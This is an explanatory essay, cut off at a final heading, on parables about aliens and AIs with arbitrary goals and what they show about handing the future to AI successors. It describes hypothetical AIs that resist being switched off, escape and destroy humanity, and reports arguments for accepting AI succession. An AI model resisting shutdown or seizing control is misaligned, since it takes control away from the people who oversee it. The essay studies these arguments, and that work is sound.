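# What parables about aliens with arbitrary goals show about AI successors

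## Why stories about aliens enter the debate on AI successors

An AI successor is an AI, or a civilisation of AIs, that takes over humanity's power to decide what the future contains. None exists yet, but researchers and philosophers disagree about how people should view the prospect, especially how much it matters if a successor's goals differ from human goals. Some think humanity should accept such minds much as parents accept children who grow up unlike them. Others respond with stories, such as one about aliens who live to sort pebbles into "correct" heaps and one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. They want to show that a person can welcome strange minds and still object to handing the future to whatever goal those minds happen to have.

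People who build AI also discuss this question. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw no future for humanity except permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent. She adds that many people she met in San Francisco count this among the better outcomes, though she had lived there for only three weeks and was relying on conversations rather than a survey. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accuses utilitarians (people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce) at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being ready to risk human extinction for it.

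### Sutton and Hanson on successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he argues that succession, either to AIs or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gives four reasons: nobody speaks for humanity with a single view of how the world should run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, and should avoid "the feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first. Children, he remarks, have always come up with values that seem strange to their parents.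 When he announced a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, he advised people to embrace this next step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Even if all four steps hold, they don't show whether a given succession would be good, and Sutton himself says that the possibilities include bad ones. Patel accepted every step but objected that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand it power despite the kinship. Sutton answered that most people have little say over who holds power today, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. He also agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. Steven Byrnes, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, notes that Sutton denies arguing for human extinction. Byrnes guesses that Sutton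 sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or banning it forever under a world dictatorship, and so overlooks a third, building AI that cares about people.

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, argues that people who compare future AIs to invading aliens are mistaking their own descendants for rivals. He counts as "genes" whatever in people shapes their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and those AIs will tend to pass these features on to the AIs they help build. Hanson compares the fear of AI with a proposal to keep everyone on Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber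 and overpower those who stayed. He says that before any space people exist, nobody has an evolutionary reason to side with Earth against them.

Hanson adds that human values will change greatly with or without AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* he writes that reason has had only a modest influence on past changes in values, that he expects no fixed human core to limit future changes, and that he sees no strong reason to favour biological descendants over "mind-space descendants". He suspects that much of the worry about AI is partiality towards one's own side, like the partiality people feel towards their nation or race. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs this charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. On his account, worried people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, and more likely to have values whose pursuit would leave the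 future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice. Carlsmith observes that the charge depends on this denial, because either claim, if true, would explain the extra fear without prejudice.

Hanson gives reasons for it. He expects early AIs to share many human habits and values because companies will build them to fill human roles. He also thinks that law and competition, more than goodwill, keep the peace among people and would keep it among AIs. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says that robots' values matter, but he objects to obsessing over how far they differ from human values because this distracts people from working out how to live in peace with powerful strangers.

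Hanson and Sutton are therefore both calm about AI successors, but for different reasons. Hanson predicts that AIs will inherit a good deal from humanity. Sutton mainly doubts that one species is entitled to decide the future, and his doubt would still apply if AIs inherited little from us. A story about aliens who share nothing with us is directly relevant to Sutton's view, but it is relevant to Hanson's only if AIs will resemble the aliens, and he rejects that comparison.

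### Soares's complaint and cosmopolitan value

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, complained in 2023 that he and his critics kept talking past each other. When he said that developers must give AI our values, listeners thought he wanted AI to share his personal tastes, such as a liking for vanilla ice cream. In fact, he would welcome a future full of weird minds enjoying themselves in ways he could hardly understand. He feared that AI would lack the wish for minds everywhere to flourish, which he and his critics both value. As he understood them, the critics assumed that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop this wish by itself, while he thought it was something rather special that humans happen to have.

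In this debate, the wish is called cosmopolitan value, which means caring that minds of every kind, however strange, have good lives and get what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, explains it through the history of moral progress in *Cosmopolitan value*, an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. People have often met strangers, found their ways repugnant or confusing, and later learned that the strangers had good things of their own. A cosmopolitan generalises from this and accepts in advance that other beings may have valuable lives that are hard to understand at first. Yudkowsky also describes cosmopolitan value in terms of what people would come to value if they knew more and thought for longer. An alien civilisation that looks bizarre and empty to us now might be one we would prize as highly as our own once we understood it.

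Yudkowsky writes that people who hold this view tend to suspect that anyone who won't let AIs find their own path has failed to learn the lesson. He describes some alignment theorists (researchers who study how to make AI pursue intended goals) as protesting that they are cosmopolitans too and grew up on the same science fiction about misunderstood aliens. In his account, the two sides agree about how widely to care but have "a difference of empirical predictions about the consequences of running a paperclip maximizer". Yudkowsky predicts that a mind with randomly chosen goals would produce almost none of the value the universe could hold, even as judged by an observer who understood that mind completely and tried hard to be generous.

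That diagnosis fits Hanson fairly well, since he does make different predictions. It fits Sutton less well. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, which is a view about what humans may rightly claim, and better forecasts would not settle it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point against Soares. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make the risks of superintelligence an academic subject, also questions what humans are entitled to. His paper *AI creation and the cosmic host* suggests that insisting on human norms at all costs may be arrogant, because humanity may be a junior member of a larger cosmic community. But he still wants the AI to be a good citizen of that community, which is a demand about its values.

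Cosmopolitan value is also less neutral than it sounds. The essay *Your terminal values are complex and not objective* points out that anybody's idea of cosmopolitanism is full of human and culture-specific concepts, many of which other humans do not share. Soares agrees that the dream of universal flourishing is human, and concludes that people must deliberately give it to AI. A sceptic might instead conclude that it has no special claim to shape the future.

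### Goals, feelings and training

A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A man may work to pay for his daughter's education because he wants her to do well. If he has no further purpose in wanting that, her doing well is one of his final goals. An arbitrary goal is a final goal that nobody outside the mind sees any reason to share, such as making heaps of a certain size. "Arbitrary" describes how the goal looks to outsiders, and the mind that has it may pursue it with great care, argue about it, and find it as obviously worthwhile as a parent finds a child's happiness.

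Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pleasure or pain. A sentient successor with a very odd goal might still enjoy its existence, and a cosmopolitan would count that enjoyment in its favour. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Hanson thinks happiness is probably common among possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy only if its makers took care to give it that ability. Nobody has settled whether present systems feel anything. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, believes some of them may already be conscious, and that other scientists dispute this.

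A trained AI gets its behaviour from a network that has been adjusted using examples and rewards. The network is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training a language model, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each number slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later, the network answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automatic checks score the results, and the computer shifts the numbers again to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring, but they can't write a line of code that specifies what the network should pursue for its own sake.

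The paperclip story, by contrast, begins with a goal the teller stipulates. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* describes an extreme possibility in which AIs pick up goals during training and then pursue them on their own for as long as they run. Human values might influence those goals, but humans might not have a veto over them. One of the main points in dispute is whether that influence would be strong enough to keep such an AI from resembling the aliens in the stories.

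### Stories as intuition pumps

An intuition pump is a thought experiment built to draw out a particular reaction rather than to prove a point by formal steps. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term in 1980, in a reply to John Searle. Searle had imagined himself in a room, knowing no Chinese, and following an English rulebook that told him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the symbols that came in. People outside would take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he would understand none of the conversation. Searle inferred that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Dennett replied that the story persuaded readers by leading them to picture one bored man with a rulebook and give little thought to the whole system, which would have to be extremely complex to hold a conversation.

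Many readers took the term "intuition pump" as an insult, but Dennett said in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) that he had never meant it that way. He considered good intuition pumps among the most useful tools philosophers have, though he thought some others were dubious and a few deceptive. He recommended testing a story by changing each of its details, like turning the knobs on a device, to see which ones the reaction depends on. He credited this test to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter.

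Aliens suit these parables because a writer can give them any goal while keeping them clever, sincere and free of malice. They also suit cosmopolitan readers who have learned to be generous towards aliens in fiction. If such readers are unmoved by an alien's project, they cannot easily attribute their reaction to prejudice against outsiders. But the freedom to invent aliens also lets a writer combine features that might never occur together in a trained AI, and readers cannot tell from their reaction alone whether this has happened.

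### Three meanings of "welcoming"

Welcoming an AI can mean tolerating it, which is to let it exist and go about its business without attacking it or trying to remake it. Hanson's advice about living in peace with strange creatures is largely of this sort. So is Sutton's "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to mutual benefit. He argued for it in a speech covered by BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*.

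Welcoming an AI can also mean giving its interests moral weight, so that harm to it counts as a reason against an action. A person may give animals' interests such weight without thinking that animals should vote. Or it can mean handing an AI control, so that its goals rather than ours decide what happens to the world. Parents give great weight to a small child's interests without letting the child make the family's decisions.

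Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a 2023 conference that people might come to regard some AIs as citizens rather than tools, that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong, and that AIs might eventually assert their place as humanity's successors. A listener could accept his view on slavery and still reject succession. The parables concern control. Nobody needs a story about pebble-sorters to decide whether to be cruel to them, and disliking the idea of a universe full of pebble heaps is no reason to harm the creatures who want one.

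The distinction between tolerating AIs and accepting them as successors may be harder to maintain in practice than in theory. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent beings gain power over time, then tolerating very capable AIs could end with them in control, even if nobody decided to hand it over. Someone who favours tolerance but opposes succession therefore needs to explain what would stop one from leading to the other, such as laws, limits on what people build, or AIs that do not seek control.

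Someone who has heard one of these stories, and felt its pull, has a number of questions to answer before relying on the reaction:

1. What happens in the story, and which parts of it has the teller simply assumed?
2. What argument is the story supposed to support, and what else would have to be true for the argument to work?
3. Could a highly intelligent mind keep an arbitrary goal, or would it think its way to a better one? The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, is an answer to this question.
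4. Which details produce the reaction? It might come from the dullness of the goal, from a lack of sentience, or from the fate of the people who stand in the way.
5. Does the same reasoning count against human values, which might look just as arbitrary to a pebble-sorter?
6. How does training give an AI its goals, and how closely would they resemble the goals of the people who supplied the examples and the scoring?
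7. What evidence about those goals can anyone find in the behaviour of current AI systems?
8. How far do the answers apply to the particular successor that someone is proposing to welcome?

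## What the stories say

Only some of the stories people use to argue against AI successors were originally about succession. The best known, about creatures who sort pebbles, satirizes the hope that a clever enough mind will work out what is right. The paperclip machine began as a brief example in a philosophy paper, and several of the alien stories are mainly about how humanity should treat aliens it meets in space. People now cite them all in the same arguments, often from memory, and tend to be vague about the details.

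### Aliens who count pebbles and stones

Yudkowsky posted *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* on 10 August 2008, during a long series of blog posts about what people mean when they call something right or wrong. It is a mock history of the Pebblesorters, a species that cares above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Their philosophers teach that the only good reason to eat, mate or work is to help with the sorting, but none of them can explain what makes a heap correct. The narrator can only guess how they came to care so much. One possibility is runaway sexual selection, in which a taste in mates and the trait that satisfies it drive each other to extremes over many generations. Another is that more powerful minds made the Pebblesorters as a work of art and then abandoned them.

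Every heap size that the Pebblesorters come to accept permanently is a prime number, a whole number above one that is divisible only by itself and one, though the story never uses the word "prime". They judge small heaps well by intuition, and heaps of 23 and 29 were common even in early times. Their intuition is less reliable for large heaps, and much of their history consists of mistakes about them.

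Three thousand years ago, a ruler called Biko made a heap of 91 pebbles and declared it correct, and his followers built many more. But 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime. Over several centuries, as the Bikonians lost power, the best-educated Pebblesorters began to feel that something was wrong with 91. Eventually they scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original, which was made of 91 gemstones, each of a different type and colour. They felt some regret, because a number of the heaps were great works of art. No later civilisation has seriously doubted that 91 is incorrect.

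In modern times two countries, Y'ha-nthlei and Y'not'ha-nthlei, fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles. It ended when a philosopher from Y'not'ha-nthlei put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. Since 19 × 103 = 1957, the two heaps prove that 1957 is not prime, but the Pebblesorters know only that they find the display extraordinarily persuasive. In the blog version, the philosopher's own country then concedes. In the version of *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* that Yudkowsky later put in a book, the enemy concedes instead, which makes more sense.

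After the war, governments avoid taking a public position on large heaps. A school of philosophers called the Heap Relativists denies that opinion about heaps has ever progressed. They say it has changed at random, and that each age sees progress only because it condemns whatever differs from itself. When someone defends the verdict on 91 by exclaiming "But… 13!", they reply that treating 13 as a good argument is just another convention. Most Pebblesorters regard this as a philosophy of despair. A reader who knows about primes can see that the Relativists are wrong about the history, because the changes of opinion did follow a rule, though nobody in the story has been able to state it.

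The Pebblesorters are now close to building AI that can improve itself, and only the Heap Relativists object. They warn that AIs might form a culture of their own and decide that heaps of 8 are correct. In the Relativists' view, such AIs would be no more wrong than the Pebblesorters. But Pebblesorter civilisation is against heaps of 8, so they say it should refuse to build AIs unless every computer has a bomb strapped to it, which would let the Pebblesorters force the machines to make heaps of 7. Yudkowsky thus has the sensible warning come from the characters with the worst general theory.

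Everyone else finds the warning absurd. They are sure that a superintelligence would see at a glance which heaps are correct, and they can't take seriously a planet-sized brain that favours 8, because "Any mind that stupid is too dumb to be a threat." They imagine that Biko had built an expected utility maximizer, a program that scores possible outcomes by a fixed formula and picks the action with the highest average score, and that his formula gave higher scores to outcomes with more heaps of 91. They reason that once the machine became smart enough, it would notice that its formula was mistaken and rewrite its own code to prefer a reasonable size such as 101 or 103.

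The Pebblesorters also point to evidence that smarter minds make smarter heaps. Richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors fought over. The Pebblesorters' nearest evolutionary relatives, the Pebpanzees, make heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a foolish heap of 9, while fish make none at all. So the Pebblesorters press on with their project of throwing algorithms together at random on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges.

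An outsider can easily see their mistake. Biko's machine could factor 91 in an instant, but it prefers 91, and learning that 91 is 7 × 13 would give it a reason to change only if it already preferred primes. The satire targets people who expect a superintelligence to become good by becoming clever, and who cite human moral progress or the difference between people and chimpanzees as evidence. The orthogonality thesis addresses the separate question of whether a very intelligent mind could keep a goal like Biko's.

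Yudkowsky's first readers drew various morals from the parable. Allan Crossman thought the main point was that belief in an objective morality is "positively dangerous" for anyone building an AI, because the builder will assume that the machine can find the right morality without help. Another reader thought that the Pebblesorters should have worked out the pattern behind their intuitions and programmed it in, instead of hoping that the AI would share those intuitions. A reader called ShardPhoenix found the analogy strained, since human morality is presumably far more complicated than a taste for primes. Someone replied that he hadn't noticed the primes until then. Another objection was that a species with computers would surely have found the pattern, but others replied that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible.

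None of this is about succession. The story has no humans, nobody in it asks whether the Pebblesorters deserve a place in the universe, and it ends before anyone has built an AI. People who cite it against AI successors add a step by imagining that the Pebblesorters, or a machine with similarly odd tastes, inherit our future, and then asking whether we would be content. The story can be used this way, but it contains little about how bad such a future would be. For example, it doesn't specify whether Pebblesorters feel anything, and the question in the title of a February 2026 post that links to the story is still whether sentient ones are possible.

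Yudkowsky used the same device in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Soares. Its fifth chapter, "Its Favorite Things", opens with intelligent aliens who care a great deal about the exact number of stones in their nests. In the passage that follows, quoted in *iabied misc discussion thread* (a page of readers' notes on the book), Yudkowsky and Soares say that most alien species, if they could arrange things exactly as they liked, probably wouldn't choose homes containing a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other things to want. They say this is as easy to predict as that your next lottery ticket will lose. Likewise, they say, most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would not choose a future "full of happy, free people", because they would not start out with preferences much like ours.

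The 2008 story made fun of creatures who expected every clever mind to share their taste in numbers. In the 2025 story, that taste stands for human happiness, and the point is that another mind would be unlikely to arrive at it by chance. The person who started the thread suspected that this was a "counting argument", which infers improbability from the number of alternatives, and doubted that it could show that engineers aiming at a small target will miss. Unlike the pebble story, the 2025 story appears in a chapter that deals with succession. Yudkowsky and Soares's online *Resources for Chapter 5* says that the printed chapter covers the question of whether it would be "a meaningful end to humanity" to let something smarter replace us.

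### Paperclips and squiggles

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom described it in a 2003 paper on ethical issues in advanced AI, as an example of an artificial mind without human motives. It would resist with all its strength any attempt to change its goal. He suggested that well-meaning programmers could create such a machine by making a serious mistake when they design its goals, and that it would then convert first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also mentioned a less obvious failure, in which a superintelligence produces a world that looks good to people now but has lost something essential to human flourishing.

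Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the best-known version of the paperclip story. A factory gives an AI the job of managing production and the final goal of maximising the number of paperclips, and the AI converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. It does this without any hostility to people, because it needs the Earth's matter and energy to reach its goal. It also avoids being switched off, since it could then make no more paperclips. Bostrom called this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, meaning that an AI covers everything it can reach with equipment that serves its goal.

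Bostrom argued that an AI could keep using resources even if its goal were a limited number of paperclips. Suppose the goal is to make at least one million. An AI that reasons carefully will never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its memory might be faulty. If it values only success and has no other use for resources, it will keep making paperclips, because each additional one slightly reduces the chance that it has failed. If the goal is exactly one million, it can keep building better equipment to count and inspect the ones it has.

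People usually credit Bostrom with the idea of a machine devoted to paperclips. But Yudkowsky also wrote about such machines in 2003, on a mailing list for futurists, and has suggested that he may have thought of the idea first. The two belonged to the same small circle at the time, and nobody has settled the question.

Versions of the paperclip story also differ in the lesson they teach. Yudkowsky has complained that the factory version loses the point. In that version, somebody asks for paperclips and gets them, so the lesson seems to be that people should word their instructions to an AI more carefully. Nobody asked the machine he had in mind for paperclips. Its makers wanted something quite different and failed to control which preferences it developed. The most efficient way to satisfy those preferences turned out to be making some tiny molecular shape, which might look a little like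 a paperclip but has no use or value to anyone else. Better instructions wouldn't have helped, because the instructions never became the machine's goal.

Soares takes this side in Soares and Bensinger's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), which Rob Bensinger expanded from Soares's shorter draft and their conversations. The essay suggests "molecular squiggle maximizer" as a better name, and many people in this circle now say "squiggles" where they once said "paperclips". Soares admits that the story is comically specific as a forecast. He uses it to contrast evolution, which favours whatever survives and spreads, with AI development, which selects systems for doing well at tasks that developers hope will require intelligence. He expects AI development to produce goals that overlap less with ours than the goals of evolved aliens would.

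Soares describes a second imaginary machine to show that a process can steer the world very precisely without feeling anything, because readers can easily picture the paperclip machine gloating over its paperclips. The second machine is a time machine that performs a random series of actions, checks whether a chosen outcome has occurred, and if not, goes back and tries another series. If it accepts only futures full of paperclips, the one future that survives will contain factories, spacecraft and defences against anyone who might interfere. To an observer, it would look as if a brilliant planner were at work, but the machine doesn't plan, learn or think. Soares doesn't claim that anyone could build it. His rough guess is that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, there is a 90% chance that fewer than 1% would be conscious, though he adds that this may be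 too extreme.

The paperclip maximizer has become a standard reply, in the debate over succession, to people who would let AIs develop in their own way. Yudkowsky predicts that even a generous observer would find almost nothing of value in the maximizer's universe. This prediction relies on the squiggle version of the story, in which the machine's products matter to nobody, and it would be harder to defend if the machine enjoyed its work.

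### Meeting aliens in space

*Three Worlds Collide*, a science-fiction novella that Yudkowsky published in instalments in early 2009, describes two alien species that, unlike a paperclip machine, have feelings, a history and a moral outlook. The humans still find it almost impossible to live alongside them. Yudkowsky says in the introduction that he wrote the story "to illustrate some points on naturalistic metaethics" (the attempt to explain what moral claims are without appealing to anything outside the natural world), along with other issues of rational conduct.

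The first part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, begins when a human ship arrives at the remains of an exploded star and meets another species that has also come to look. The Babyeaters are crystalline aliens whose ancestors produced far more young than they could feed. Groups survived by eating most of the children, and any parent who held back its own was cheating the others. Over time this became the centre of their morality, with eating one's children as their model of unselfish behaviour. The children are conscious when they are eaten, and they die slowly. The Babyeaters sincerely believe that eating them is right, and they pity humans for not doing the same.

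Then a third ship arrives. It belongs to the Superhappies, who are far more advanced, make no division between thoughts and genes, and live in almost continuous pleasure. They can't bear suffering anywhere, including in humans. They propose to change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious. Humans would lose pain and much of the unhappiness that comes with love and embarrassment. The Superhappies would change too, for the sake of fairness. They and the humans would take on some of the Babyeaters' tastes, including eating offspring that are not yet conscious.

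Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity submits to the change. In the other, members of the crew blow up a star to cut the route to the rest of human space, killing billions of people. Yudkowsky called the second the "true" ending. Of all the stories, this one is closest to the situation Sutton describes, in which a more capable civilisation takes charge of what happens next, though its goals are far from arbitrary. The Superhappies are kind and very happy, and they offer to compromise. People who object to them have to explain what their future would lack, because they can't say it would be empty.

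In their 2022 essay, Soares and Bensinger recommend the novella because its aliens differ from people, while most science fiction offers humans in funny suits. Soares also imagines meeting ant-people who would like to murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, and whom only a treaty and a strong defence hold back. The humans are charmed anyway. They trade with the ant-people, love them for adding variety to the universe, and draw cartoons in which ants discover the meaning of friendship. They answer "Oh, you cheeky ants!" when the ant-people explain that they have no such feelings and still long to commit murder.

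Soares uses this exchange to argue that goodwill towards strange minds need not depend on their returning it. It also supports his claim that cosmopolitan value belongs to us and that other minds may lack it. The ant-people are clever enough to keep a treaty, but their cleverness hasn't made them care about anyone else.

Soares uses two more examples to show the limits of this goodwill. The Fuzzies are a small, technologically immature species living on a planet inside the ant-people's territory, and the ant-people are about to wipe them out. Soares says that humans should try to buy the Fuzzies' safety through trade, because war is a wasteful way to settle a conflict, but should not care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people. The Blight, whose name seems to come from a malign superintelligence in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, has taken over regions of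 space. It looks vaguely alive but is clearly not sentient. Soares would preserve some of it in museums and clean up the rest. He thinks a cosmopolitan who treated blighted matter as no worse than any other kind would be lying.

Soares likes the ant-people, so his sympathy does not depend on a creature being harmless. He is also unsure whether it depends on sentience. He thinks the most common kind of alien may have no experiences and still count as something like a brother, with a complex mind and a strange culture. He finds it plausible that humanity would rather share the universe with such creatures than have it to itself. But he guesses, with little confidence, that the future would be much less valuable if ordinary humans shaped it without a superintelligence's help than if humans who had thought everything through with such help did. He guesses that its value would drop sharply again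 if a random alien species were in charge, and again if a random misaligned AI were.

In 2023 Soares wrote two parables for critics who, he thought, took his fear of AI for a fondness for his own tastes. The first again features ants. Life from Earth has spread happily to the stars when it meets the Ant Queen's Horde. The Earthlings are delighted to find fellow sentients. The drones reply that they would prefer to kill the Earthlings and take their resources, but the Earthlings are too strong, so they offer to trade. Puzzled, the Earthlings remember stories in which apparently vicious aliens turned out to value other minds once they recognised them. The drones explain, for a fee, that only the Ant Queen is sentient and that they want everything for her. When the Earthlings ask whether all sentient beings respect one another's desires, the drones answer that this is a human idea.

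Nothing terrible happens, because the humans are strong. The parable is a counterexample to the belief that another mind will return our concern once it understands us, because the drones understand humans perfectly well and still don't return it. It doesn't describe how the ants would treat a weaker humanity, but humans facing an AI successor would be in that weaker position.

### The puppet shows

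The second parable of 2023 takes place in an AI laboratory, where two people talk while a system trains. One of them doubts that an AI would pursue a single thing as devotedly as the paperclip story requires. The other replies that humans would look just as single-minded to a mind that cared about something else. Given the chance, we would turn galaxy after galaxy into happy civilisations full of strange futuristic people, and would never decide that we had enough and could spare a galaxy for titanium cubes. The doubter accepts this but then objects that an AI's values surely wouldn't be that simple.

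At that moment the system becomes superintelligent and escapes. It burns all life on Earth for fuel, including every human, then takes apart the Sun and sets off for other stars at close to the speed of light. It also burns the young alien civilisations it finds around some of those stars. With everything it has gathered, it fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures perform exaggerated dances that satisfy abstract drives it picked up in training. Nobody watches the shows, because the AI never had feelings and long ago had itself dismantled to avoid wasting resources on an audience that could go into more shows.

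Soares then concedes to the doubter that the puppet shows are complex. Because of a quirk in how the AI's drives settled, no two things the puppets say are alike, and small changes around them alter what they say. He asks whether this makes the story a happy one.

The puppet example avoids a common complaint about paperclips, that no real AI would want anything so repetitive. The puppets also somewhat resemble us, as one might expect from an AI that learned from human material, but only on the surface. Paul Christiano objected that the scenario was implausible in ways that went beyond Soares's literal claim, and that its emotional force came largely from the AI not caring enough about existing people to spare them. The parable does combine the killing with the desolation, so a reader who recoils from it may be reacting to the burning of every child on Earth, to the empty theatres, or to both.

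### Comparing the stories

The stories also differ widely in how their minds get their goals. The alien species mostly got theirs from evolution, and Bostrom's machine got its goal from its designers. Only the puppet-show AI has a goal that clearly comes from training. Yudkowsky's squiggle maximizer comes close, since its makers aimed at something else and it ended up wanting squiggles, but the basic idea is older than today's methods of training language models.

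In the table, "monotonous" means that an outsider would see much the same thing repeated wherever the mind was in control. "Not stated" means that the story leaves the matter open, though many people who retell it add their own assumption.

| Mind and story | Final goal | How it came by the goal | Sentient? | Does it kill? | Monotonous? | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pebblesorters (2008) | Correct heaps, in fact prime ones | Unknown; perhaps sexual selection, perhaps other minds made them | Not stated | Yes, one another, in wars over heaps | Partly; heaps everywhere, but also art and philosophy | No |
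| Biko's imagined AI (2008) | Heaps of 91 | Biko writes it in | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Nest-building aliens (2025) | The right number of stones in a nest | Evolution, it seems | Not central to the point | Not central to the point | Not central to the point | No |
| Bostrom's paperclip maximizer (2003, 2014) | As many paperclips as possible | A design mistake, or a factory's instruction | Not stated | Yes, by converting the Earth | Yes | No |
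| Squiggle maximizer (Yudkowsky's later version) | A tiny molecular pattern | An accident that its makers did not intend | Probably not, on Soares's guess | Yes | Yes | In effect, yes |
| Babyeaters (2009) | A way of life centred on eating most of their young | Evolution | Yes | Yes, their own children | No | No |
| Superhappies (2009) | Pleasure, and an end to suffering everywhere | Evolution, then deliberate change | Yes | They aim to alter other species, not to kill them | Disputable; much of human life would go | No |
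| Ant-people (2022) | Their own increase, with our corpses as nests | Evolution | Left open | They would if they could, and they threaten the Fuzzies | No | No |
| The Blight (2022) | Not stated | Not stated | No | Not stated; it ruins what it covers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ant Queen's Horde (2023) | Resources for the queen | Not stated | Only the queen | It would if humans were weaker | Not stated | No |
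| Puppet-show AI (2023) | Shows that satisfy its abstract drives | Drives it learned in training | No | Yes, all life on Earth and young alien civilisations | No two utterances alike, but puppet shows everywhere | Yes |

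## What argument the stories support

People who tell these stories rarely spell out the conclusion they want listeners to draw. When someone uses them against the idea of welcoming any AI successor at all, they belong to an argument with five steps:

1. A very capable mind could have almost any final goal.
2. A future devoted to some of those goals would be worth little, even to someone who cares about all minds.
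3. So capability alone does not make a successor good.
4. AI built by present methods would probably have one of the goals that lead to such a future.
5. So handing over to it would probably lose most of what matters.

Steps 1 to 3 are about what could happen, while steps 4 and 5 are about what probably would happen. A person can consistently accept that some possible successors would be bad and still expect the one that companies are building to be fairly good.

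### What one counterexample can do

Step 3 is that what a smart successor wants isn't always good. One exception is enough to prove this, just as 9 is enough to prove that not every odd number above one is prime. But one exception doesn't show how common exceptions are. Seven of the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 are prime, while fewer than one in six of those from 3 to a million are, and 9 is an exception in both ranges. Similarly, if a paperclip maximizer is possible, and a universe of paperclips would be nearly worthless, then some smart successors would be bad. The example doesn't show whether they would be one in a million or almost all of them.

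The exception can be imaginary, because the general claim covers minds that nobody has built. But the mind has to be possible, and a story can describe something impossible. For example, a novelist could write about a mathematician who finds the largest prime number, even though none exists. Support for step 1 therefore has to come from the orthogonality thesis, not from the story. The story is more useful for step 2, because it gives listeners a specific future to judge.

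How well the paperclip story works also depends on why the listener thinks any smart successor would be good. Some people expect smart minds to arrive at good goals. In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the post with the ant and puppet parables, one reader hoped that any AI able to reflect on the question would come to want positive experiences for all sentient beings. The paperclip story won't move this reader much, because they doubt that an AI like the one in the story could exist. Other people think no goal is better than any other. If the paperclip story bothers them, they learn that they do prefer some futures to others.

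Step 4 needs a different kind of support, such as evidence about what training rewards, how goals form in a network, and how present systems behave. Two more readers of Soares's post argued against him on these grounds. One suggested that humans became cosmopolitan because they evolved among many others and benefited from helping them, and that training AIs in settings that reward cooperation might have a similar effect. The other imagined an AI made up of many specialists that compete and coordinate, and suggested that such an AI would come to value preserving this variety. Neither showed that training works this way, but researchers could look for evidence for or against both ideas, which they could not do for the Ant Queen's Horde.

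Soares's own guesses show that step 4 depends little on the alien stories. In the 2022 essay, he and Bensinger sort possible aliens by whether they are sentient and whether they would turn galaxies into something worthwhile. Soares guesses that many more species would be "brethren" with strange but admirable civilisations than would be squiggle maximizers, though he says he could easily be wrong. He expects much worse from AI because he thinks training shapes goals differently from how evolution does. His pessimism about AI therefore depends on a claim about training, and he could hold it without the alien stories. The 2025 story of the nest-building aliens accompanies an argument that an AI's goals are unlikely to include happy, free people, and this argument would be no stronger or weaker without the aliens.

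People can also object to succession without accepting step 4. If the chance of a worthless successor were 5%, handing over would probably go well, so step 5 would be false. But that chance of permanently losing almost everything might still be a good reason to refuse, or at least to wait. This more cautious argument requires only that the chance be large enough to worry about, but a story can't establish even that, because it shows at most that the bad outcome is possible.

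### Why a cosmopolitan can object to a goal

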